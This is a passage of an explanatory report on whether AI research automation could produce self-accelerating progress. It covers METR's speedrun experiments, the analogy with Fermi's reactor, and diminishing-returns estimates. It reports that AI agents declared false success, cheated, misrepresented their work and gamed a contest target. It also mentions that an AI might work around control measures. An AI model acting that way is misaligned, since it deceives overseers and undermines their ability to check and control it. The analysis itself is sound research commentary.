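Standard models of AI research treat knowledge as a single number, which makes all discoveries interchangeable, so AI help speeds up progress permanently. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a jump, and then progress returns to the human rate. Outside observers might not see the jumps, because companies release models often, people also use AI in their own work, and human discoveries can open up new easy improvements for agents to find.

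Cunningham and Shetty guess that easy improvements are scarce in training large models from scratch, where changes are expensive to test, and plentiful in prompts and the programs surrounding a model. If they are right, the experiments people can afford to run are the ones most likely to overstate how well agents can improve AI.

The model can also produce a self-sustaining loop. In the version for AI research, every apple picked makes the next robot taller. The loop sustains itself without human help if

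(density of apples at the robot's present height) × (height gained per apple) > 1.

The outcome depends on whether there are enough improvements just beyond the reach of present agents. Nobody has measured how common such improvements are, and the paper presents the dynamic version only as a proof of concept.

The fixed reach is the least realistic part. An agent with more time or money can sometimes find things it would otherwise have missed, as Fable 5 did after its first day. But even without a hard limit, agents can lose to people at large budgets if their returns fall faster than people's.

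### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, measures the crossing point as an agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the experts below that budget and worse value above it. The budget includes the cost of the chips used for experiments as well as the cost of running the model, so an agent gets no credit for progress that came from heavy spending on computing.

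METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, first estimating what an improvement costs when people make it. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records, a total improvement of 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the work behind each record and arrived at roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

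It then had six models start from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments used 70–90% of the budget.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their code, because training times vary a little by chance. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

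The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the ideas were good. GPT-5.5 noticed from its timing logs that the code for loading data was slow and rewrote it, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch. Other changes exploited the contest's exact target, for instance by freezing part of the network once the model was within 0.001 of it. The agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings, and the maintainer described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely new combinations of a few numbers.

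The horizon is uncertain because it depends on how much people are assumed to need for each 1% speedup. If they need only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, slightly below GPT-5.5's. If they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The actual speedups of 1% to 1.5% don't depend on this assumption and are a better guide to how much the agents contributed.

Estimates of how much human work an agent can replace show a similar spread. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week in one place and around a month in another. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to 22 hours at METR's wage. Part of the difference may arise because the starting point already included improvements that other agents had found, which left fewer easy ones to find.

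METR also says its experimental setup was wasteful, although it thinks a more efficient one would not have raised the final speedup by much. A bigger reservation is that newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the results underwhelming but noted that the newest generation could change that. Prime Intellect's runs give this some support. In the same 24 hours, Fable 5 closed about five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5 and two and a half times as much as Opus 4.8. But those agents started well behind the human record, where more easy improvements were left, so the results don't show how Fable 5 would do from METR's starting point.

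### Failures, and whether newer models still have them

A speedrun tells the agent exactly what to optimise. Research usually doesn't. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have a team of six AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems. They identified six recurring problems:

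- The agents fell back on methods and tools that were common in their training data.
- When an idea proved hard to implement, they drifted towards something simpler.
- They lost track of earlier decisions during long projects.
- They declared success when the results had plainly failed.
- They lacked knowledge that specialists in the field would have.
- They had poor taste in designing experiments.

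Newer models have made the most progress on long projects. An agent that is still finding improvements after several days and hundreds of experiments has stayed on task, at least when its work is regularly scored against the goal. Specialist knowledge also seems to have improved, judging by GPT-5.5's data-loading code and TTT-Discover's work on TriMul.

Models have continued to make false claims of success over several generations. METR still had to prompt its agents to keep going, because they often declared a task finished without trying very hard. Chan and colleagues write that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In a speedrun, someone can check a claim by running the code again, but a false claim in an open-ended project might take a researcher days to uncover.

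The evidence on AI systems' research taste conflicts. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations. They also note that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But in a November 2026 test, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, the same work its own staff do, and the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

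These findings are compatible if choosing among ideas already written down is easier than coming up with a good one. Replacing researchers depends on coming up with good ideas. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, says the early answer from Epoch AI's InnovationEval is "No".

### Putting the improved model to work

Most of these experiments stop once the AI has found a better method. Fable 5 can speed up the training of a model the size of GPT-2, but nobody then uses the small model to do research. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the speedruns measure how strongly capability affects algorithmic progress, but not how strongly that progress raises the capability of the next researcher.

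The Darwin Gödel Machine is the most recursive experiment here because it uses each improved agent to make further improvements. But its underlying model is fixed, so levelling off completely at 50% would have been very weak evidence about a loop that trains new models, and its success is not much stronger evidence.

In a proper test, experimenters would let an AI improve the training method for a model of its own size, then train that model and give both models the same research problem from the same starting point. They would repeat this for several generations, with no extra chips or human help, to see whether the gains grew or shrank. Only a few companies could afford it, and each round would take months if it included a full training run.

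Comparing successive commercial models offers a partial substitute. In Prime Intellect's contest, Opus 4.8 closed 16% of the gap in 24 hours, and its successor Opus 5 closed 36%. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to speed up a training script using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The newer models are clearly better at this kind of research, but human work and a great deal of extra computing also went into making them, and these comparisons can't separate those contributions from the AI's own.

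## The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

A loop in which AI improves AI could grow with each round or die away. Physicists faced the same uncertainty about uranium in 1939 and resolved it by measuring one number, the *multiplication factor* k. Writers on AI have used the comparison since 1950, mostly to argue that a small change in a system can greatly change its behaviour.

### Fission, k and generation time

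When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the nucleus can split into two fragments, a process called fission. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, explains that each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Many never do, because they escape from the uranium or some other material absorbs them.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. If each fission releases 2.2 neutrons, for example, k is 1 when about 45% of them cause another fission.

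When k is below 1 the reaction dies out, though not immediately. One starting fission causes k more, those cause k², and so on, so the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

That comes to 2 fissions at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so a given increase in k adds far more fissions when k is already close to 1.

When k is exactly 1 the reaction is critical, and it continues at a steady level. Above 1 it grows, and after n generations one fission has become k<sup>n</sup>. At k = 2 the number doubles every generation. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes

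ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations.

How long that takes depends on the *generation time*, the average time between a fission and the fissions it causes. If each generation takes a thousandth of a second, 1,155 generations take just over a second, but if each takes six months, which would be reasonable for AI models, they take nearly six centuries.

Almost all the neutrons from a fission are *prompt*, meaning they emerge within a trillionth of a second, according to *Critical Assemblies* (2021). About 0.6% are *delayed*, because they come from fragments that break down later. Wartime measurements in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* put the half-lives of these fragments between 2.5 and 57 seconds. If the delayed neutrons arrive ten seconds late on average, they add 0.06 seconds to the average generation time, which is far longer than a prompt neutron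 takes to cause a fission. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains that this delay makes a reactor slow enough to control.

### The start-up of Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first self-sustaining reactor, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a pile of almost 400 tons of graphite bricks, many of them with lumps of uranium inside. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and the rest tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235.

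Each new layer of bricks raised k, because neutrons had further to travel before they could escape. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so short chains of fissions were always starting and dying out inside the unfinished pile. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives the readings.

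| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 42 |
| 36 | 470 |
| 47 | 1,940 |
| 51 | 4,400 |
| 54 | 12,400 |
| 57 | no steady level |

The reading nearly tripled over the three layers from 51 to 54. Fermi located the threshold without crossing it by plotting a quantity that would fall to zero at criticality. The curve pointed to about layer 56. The team built one layer more than that and kept k below 1 with cadmium strips, which absorb neutrons.

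On 2 December 1942, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod in steps. Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* describes how the neutron count rose and then levelled off after each step. The formula for k below 1 predicts this, since each such value of k gives a finite total. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, and the pile reached about half a watt before Fermi shut it down. The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* adds that a colleague stood by with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held an emergency rod.

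Yudkowsky tells this story at the start of his 2013 paper, and most of his figures agree with Fermi's. Fermi gives k as about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. But Yudkowsky writes that the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi reports a doubling roughly every minute. Two minutes is Fermi's *relaxation time*, in which the level grows by a factor of about 2.7, and it corresponds to a doubling time of 83 seconds. Yudkowsky or his source may have confused the relaxation time with the doubling time, or the rod may not have been fully out on the first day, which would have slowed the growth.

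The length of the run is doubtful too. Yudkowsky and the Department of Energy both give 28 minutes, but Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says the pile ran critical for 4.5 minutes. Fermi's conversion from foil readings to power implies that the unfinished pile was already producing about 0.003 watts at layer 54. If power had doubled every two minutes from that level for 28 minutes, it would have reached nearly 50 watts, so the climb to half a watt must have been shorter.

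Neither correction affects Yudkowsky's main point about the delayed neutrons. Without them, k would have been 1.0006 × 0.994, or about 0.9946, and one fission would have led to about 185 in all before the chain stopped. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. Fermi found that with one rod a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, and an operator could easily hold the pile steady by hand. Yudkowsky writes that if k had been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

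The margin for this kind of control is narrow. Once k passes about 1.006, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and it grows too fast for anyone to react in time. The pile had gone a tenth of the way from criticality to that point.

### From minds to robot factories

Turing used the comparison in 1950 to answer the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. He thought most human minds are sub-critical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces less than one further idea on average. In a few minds, a single idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine like that, and admitted that the passage was meant to encourage belief and was not a convincing argument. Turing's comparison doesn't include self-improvement, because in it, having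 ideas doesn't make a mind better at having them.

In Yudkowsky's paper, k stands for the return on the effort an AI puts into improving itself. He says he is not arguing by analogy and uses the nuclear pile only as a simple starting case. He then describes three possibilities.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". One argument for a fizzle is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so w units of work yield only log(w) of improvement. The natural logarithm of a million units of work is about 13.8. Adding those 13.8 units to the original million and taking the logarithm again raises the result by only about 0.00001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In that case, people could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it wouldn't be worth the cost.

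If k is slightly above 1, AI progress speeds up gradually, the outcome he associates with Hanson, because each AI system contributes little compared with billions of people. If the "prompt" k is well above 1, a hard takeoff follows, because the AI can reinvest its gains at once.

This use of "prompt" is the most helpful part of the comparison, because AI also has fast and slow loops. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.95 further improvements through software and another 0.1 through better chips. The total is 1.05, so the process grows, but only as fast as factories can produce the chips. If the software contribution then rises to 1.01, the process can grow at the speed of software alone. This increase of just 0.06 might shorten the timescale from decades to months. AI can keep improving if the total exceeds 1, but a very fast takeoff requires the software contribution alone to exceed 1.

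Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the analogy in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* notes that a supercritical pile contains the same kind of neutrons as a subcritical one. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, but the pile then behaves completely differently. They suspect that something similar separated humans from chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same parts but are a third or a quarter of the size. They concede that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, and say their case for the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

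When GPT-4 was still a rumour, Tomas B suggested on LessWrong that to reach criticality, a model would need to understand the code that produced it and have some scientific intuition and common sense, and thought this was no longer far away. A commenter replied that the models of the time were like nuclear fuel with too little uranium-235. They could write code that sometimes worked, but the first round of self-improvement would fail, so there would be no second. The commenter thought that models would one day be good enough, and that things would then happen very quickly.

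This was probably right about those models, but it is out of date, because models now write most of the code at some AI companies. The commenter was also partly wrong to say that nothing happens with fuel below weapons grade, since Chicago Pile-1 ran on unenriched uranium. Reed explains that slowing the neutrons has the same effect as enriching the fuel. If the comparison holds, a better arrangement of programs around a mediocre model might start the loop before a much better model exists. The experiments with such programs give this idea modest support. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with a fixed model, but those gains were probably limited.

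Another commenter extended "AGI criticality" to the physical economy. In this version, AI systems run robots that mine, manufacture, and build more robots and computers, while people still supply whatever the machines can't make. The machines don't need scientific genius because they only have to build variations on existing technology. Most of the steps are also easy to check, such as testing whether a solar panel delivers power in sunlight.

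Here k is the number of new robots that a robot helps to make before it wears out. A robot that lasts five years and accounts for 0.3 new robots a year has a k of 1.5. But k also depends on human work. If each new robot still needs a week of skilled human work, growth slows once there aren't enough skilled people, as the commenter acknowledges. The generation time is also years, so physical criticality is a better argument that the economy would be transformed than that the transformation would be sudden.

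### Does a threshold mean a sudden jump?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues for a gradual takeoff. He reasons that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so when many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. He therefore expects AI that is only moderately good at self-improvement to come before AI that excels at it, and to be changing the world already by the time the better AI arrives. In his "slow" takeoff, which would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

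Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in writing in September 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that an almost-critical pile had come before the first critical one: "Yes, one hour earlier." He also pointed out that small differences in k matter a lot near the threshold. When k is 0.999, one fission leads to a thousand and the reaction stops, while at 1.001 the reaction doubles every 693 generations until something else intervenes. Yudkowsky thought that AI which was mediocre at self-improvement might come a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that was great at it.

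The history of the pile gives both some support. Reed counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946. A French group built six of them between March 1939 and January 1940, and Fermi's group built dozens before the one that went critical. Physicists had therefore worked with sub-critical piles for more than three years and learned a great deal from them, which is the kind of warning Christiano expects. But none of those piles produced useful power, so someone who judged progress by electricity output would have seen none.

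Christiano's argument shows that weaker versions will probably come first, but not that they will come years earlier or be useful enough for the world to notice. Yudkowsky's reply shows that a smooth increase in k is compatible with an abrupt change in output, but not that k for AI will pass through the region near 1 in an hour.

The formula for k below 1 makes the disagreement more precise. Human research corresponds to the steady supply of outside neutrons, and k is the amount of further progress that AI produces from each unit of progress. People and AI together then make 1/(1 − k) times as much progress as people would alone. If k started at 0.5 and rose by 0.1 a year, research would go at 2 times the human rate at first, then 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 times, and would reach the threshold after five years. If k rose from 0.5 to 1 in five days, research would pass through the same stages in those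 five days. This assumes that generations are short, since at k = 0.9 it takes 22 generations for 90% of the eventual progress to arrive. In both cases research accelerates before the threshold, but the faster k rises, the less warning this gives.

Christiano used a similar measure in the debate. He asked Yudkowsky to consider the point at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, which is a k of 0.5 in the terms used here. The next doubling might take six months, he said, and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, there would be infinitely many within a year. Christiano therefore also expected a very fast final stage. But he couldn't see why AI would need to double its ability in ten seconds before it overtook human researchers, when doubling in a year could be enough.

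Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rate of AI progress well enough to identify such a point. He also asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, limited the pace of the whole field. Christiano answered that the measure already accounts for such delays, and that if they always dominated, his prediction would be wrong.

Events since 2021 favour Christiano's view that AI would go through a long mediocre stage. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, which would speed up programming a great deal well before any transformation of the world. This is roughly what happened. AI has been mediocre at self-improvement since at least 2025, when AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train Gemini by about 1%, and this stage has already lasted far longer than a month. Gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a later innovation that raises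 k abruptly.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for such an innovation is the evolution of humans. He argues that a chimpanzee has nearly all the same biological equipment as a human but doesn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. The research group AI Impacts offers two replies in its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. First, evolution was not selecting for spaceflight or science, so a similar process that did aim at them might well have produced creatures somewhat worse at them than humans along the way. Second, human success may come largely from language and the sharing of discoveries rather than from much better individual brains. Current AI systems learn from human writing from the start, so they may already have much of that benefit.

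AI Impacts also considers whether feedback implies a jump. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive in a single advance, and it had confirmed only about five technological cases of more than ten years. Each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the one before, so the loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look like one from outside if growth became fast enough. Positive feedback is common and rarely goes far enough to dominate everything else, so AI Impacts wants a specific reason to think that AI will be exceptional.

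Nuclear weapons, one of the confirmed cases, were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts doubts that they were a jump per dollar. It suggests that when people know crossing a threshold will be very valuable, they spend heavily to cross it, and the expense uses up much of the gain. This is a fair point about AI, since companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It is weaker if the threshold comes as a surprise, because nobody can spend in proportion to a gain they don't foresee.

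Christiano also said he would expect a hard takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then started using it. The sudden change would probably be very large. This would be like adding uranium to the pile with all the control rods in, then pulling them all out at once.

### What would k be for AI?

The comparison shows that a gradual change in the cause can produce a threshold effect. It doesn't give a value of k for AI, and what k should count is unclear. Fissions are interchangeable, but one AI improvement might cut the cost of training by 1% and another by half. A sensible k would have to account for the size of improvements, for instance by measuring how much further progress AI generates after a 1% gain. The condition in the apple-picking model has this form, but nobody has measured its terms.

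Even Fermi could not have calculated k from theory and earlier tests precisely enough to locate the threshold. He concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the margin by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. He found the threshold by taking readings as the pile grew. To do the same, an AI company would have to record how much its models speed up its own research while human effort and compute stay constant.

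A fixed k above 1 is also less dramatic than it sounds. It produces steady exponential growth, so it would fail Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration. Yudkowsky himself treats the ordinary world economy as a case of k slightly above 1. For growth to accelerate, k has to rise or the generations have to get shorter. (The returns to research effort, r, also have a threshold at 1, but in the basic models it separates slowing growth from accelerating growth.)

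The value of k also does not determine where growth stops. Yudkowsky gives 2.3 as a typical value in a nuclear explosion. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, and with k at 2.3, a chain starting from one fission would consume all of them in fewer than seventy generations. In practice the heat blows the material apart first, and a badly designed bomb scatters most of its fuel without using it. A software loop could likewise start with a high k and stop early, once it has made most of the improvements that existing chips allow.

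Large effects can also come long after the threshold. Ten days after the first run, Fermi took the pile up to about 200 watts, but no higher, because radiation would have reached people outside the building. Within two years, according to Reed, engineers had built large reactors at Hanford in Washington State that produced 250 megawatts, 500 million times the output of the first run. This required a very large industrial project. AI could skip most such construction if it improved only through software, but not if it needed new chips or laboratories.

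Control rods have rough equivalents in AI. A company could stop using its models for research, or a government could restrict the supply of chips. Any one of the cadmium strips in Fermi's pile was enough to stop the reaction, but a single company's decision would have much less effect if its competitors carried on. Yudkowsky also notes that uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals of its own might look for ways around a restriction. Rods also work only if somebody has time to use them, and Fermi had time because he stayed well inside the range where delayed neutrons determined how fast the reaction grew.

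The idea of a stable k is the weakest part of the comparison. Even in the pile, k drifted slightly, and Fermi's operators occasionally had to move a rod by a centimetre or two to compensate for changes in air pressure. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) also lists a September 1942 report on the effect of temperature. In AI research the drift could be far larger, because each discovery changes both the researcher and the stock of discoveries still to be made. The table shows the size of successive generations when k begins at 1.2 and then falls by 1% per generation, stays the same, or rises by 1%.

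| Generation | k falls | k stays at 1.2 | k rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 38 | 254 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 1,470 | 3.5 million |

After ten generations all three processes are growing, and an observer with imperfect measurements might not be able to tell them apart. By the fortieth, one has nearly died out and another has grown more than a millionfold. For AI, whether k rises or falls probably matters more than its starting value. The direction depends on whether the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the AI's ability to make them.

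## Diminishing returns to research

As AI improves, it can do more research, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that combines these two effects. He meant it for whole economies with human researchers, but writers on AI have adopted it with small changes. Most technical arguments about whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down now start from it.

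### Papers and copies

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes a toy model in which a company has a fixed stock of chips and one AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute the system needs, so after two months the company can run two copies on the same chips.

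Suppose the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

Now suppose the second halving takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two copies finish the second in a month and a half, and four copies finish the third in a little over a month, so progress speeds up. Discoveries get harder in both versions, but progress accelerates if each doubling of the workforce takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it takes more.

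### The growth equation

Jones's equation allows the same comparison for real data. Let A be software efficiency and E be research effort, and begin with the simplest possible assumption, that every researcher adds a fixed percentage to efficiency each year:

(1/A) dA/dt = E, in suitable units.

A constant number of researchers then produces steady exponential growth forever. Paul Romer's 1990 theory of economic growth works in this way.

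Researchers also get in each other's way, which can be allowed for by raising E to a power λ (lambda). Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 62% if λ is 0.7. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of studies from many fields that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

The last step is to let ideas get harder to find, by multiplying the growth rate by A<sup>−β</sup>. If β (beta) is 1, the same team makes half the percentage progress once efficiency has doubled. If β is 0, ideas never get any harder. The full equation is

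(1/A) dA/dt = A<sup>−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>, or equivalently dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>.

When people do the research, E depends on hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on A. Doubling the efficiency with which a model runs doubles the number of copies, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues point out that better *training* efficiency produces more capable systems instead of more numerous ones. To keep the mathematics the same, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains too, which they call potentially questionable. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

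dA/dt = cA<sup>p</sup>, where p = 1 + λ − β and c is a constant.

The growth rate is therefore cA<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*. (Toby Ord's paper uses the letter r for the power p, which has caused some confusion.)

| r | Growth rate as A rises | Path of A over time |
|---|---|---|
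| Below 1 | Falls | A power of time |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | Exponential |
| Above 1 | Rises | Faster than exponential |

This is a special case of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues use. The direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is 1 − β and the loop through AI researchers adds λ, so the total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. If r is below 1, Good's intelligence explosion doesn't follow, even if every machine designs a better successor.

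### Worked doubling times

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They set the first doubling at about 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how often software improvements alone double training efficiency.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For progress to become ten times faster, A must double log<sub>2</sub>(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take

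4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, the difference is −0.3 and each doubling takes 2<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 1.23 times as long as the last. The table compares the two cases with steady exponential growth.

| Doublings completed | Months at λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months at r = 1 | Months at λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
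|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 6 | 15 | 27 | 48 |
| 9 | 17 | 40.5 | 107 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient. Even in the slowest case, this takes less than nine years, with no new chips and no human researchers.

r determines whether progress speeds up, but λ − β determines how strongly. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the example's figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, but they call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

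Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged at 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up then takes 32 months instead of 17, and 17 doublings of efficiency instead of eight or nine. Efficiency would have to rise about 130,000-fold, rather than a few hundredfold, without r falling below 1 before then. Anyone who accepts the estimate of r but not that of λ should therefore expect a much weaker acceleration.

The same difference explains why Forethought gives another figure for r = 0.7. It calculates that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Its calculation leaves out the losses from adding researchers, which in effect sets λ to 1 and β to 1.43.

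The 17-month figure could be too long because it assumes research starts at the current pace, whereas the arrival of millions of AI researchers would probably speed it up at once. Forethought guesses that the doubling time would drop to a month or two. If it dropped to one month and r were 0.7, efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in a bit under a year before progress became much slower.

### How r differs from k

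Like r, the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor has a threshold at 1, but a constant k above 1 gives only steady exponential growth. AI research would grow that way if r were exactly 1. If r were above 1, the growth rate itself would rise, as it would in a reactor whose k kept increasing.

The two processes differ even more below the threshold, where a chain reaction dies out but AI progress only slows down. Progress continues because a better algorithm remains in use and all the AI copies running on it can look for the next one, whereas a neutron is absorbed when it causes a fission. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, efficiency eventually grows as time to the power 3.3, so a laboratory that has run ten times as long has software about 2,000 times as efficient.

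"Fizzle" is therefore a misleading word for what happens when r is below 1. The value of r mainly affects how fast AI improves after full automation. It has little bearing on whether AI can get past human level, since A eventually passes any given level in the equation. However, the equation leaves out the limits that real chips impose.

### Estimates from the economy and from chess

Researchers estimate r from the history of human research. If efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, the terms A<sup>−β</sup> and E<sup>λ</sup> must cancel out, which happens when

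r = (growth rate of efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research effort).

Using the result to predict what AI researchers would do also assumes that the difficulty of finding new ideas affects human and AI effort in the same way, as Cunningham and colleagues state.

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In 2020 they reported that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had needed far more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. In their data for the whole US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, which gives an r of 0.27. Their own method gives 0.32. If AI research were like this, with λ at 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

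Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and got a similar value, about 0.25. But they also found that productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 years of data contain only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A standard test couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The low value of r therefore depends on a prior belief that research drives productivity. That belief is reasonable, but the number of researchers may be a poor measure of what drives productivity.

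Returns also vary widely between fields. Forethought cites Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that they may be too high. These are around twenty times the figure for the US economy, so an average across industries is little help in estimating returns to AI research.

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day to check proposed changes. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55% a year, by that of research effort, 23%, gives an r of 2.4. A full statistical fit gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

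Dividing the rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort gives a misleading estimate of returns when a field has not settled into steady growth. A young project can improve very quickly even with constant effort, because it starts with many easy improvements. If effort is also rising, the calculation treats all of the improvement as a result of that rise and overestimates the returns. Most estimates for AI use a single average growth rate, so they could contain the same error without anyone being able to detect it.

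An estimate of 0.83 would put the program's returns just short of the threshold, but the standard error is too large to rule out values above it. The fitted exponents, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, imply that each doubling would take only 6% longer than the last. The number of tests is also closer to a measure of computing than of labour, so the result is harder to apply to a laboratory full of AI researchers.

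### Estimates for AI software

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for efficiency growth in each field. They combined it with a count of the people who had published on the subject and with deliberately vague prior assumptions, under which r could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 37. Even one observation narrowed this range a great deal.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
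|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The first and last rows cover older branches of computer science, which are less relevant to current AI. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that the number of authors is a poor measure of effort, so the true uncertainty is larger.

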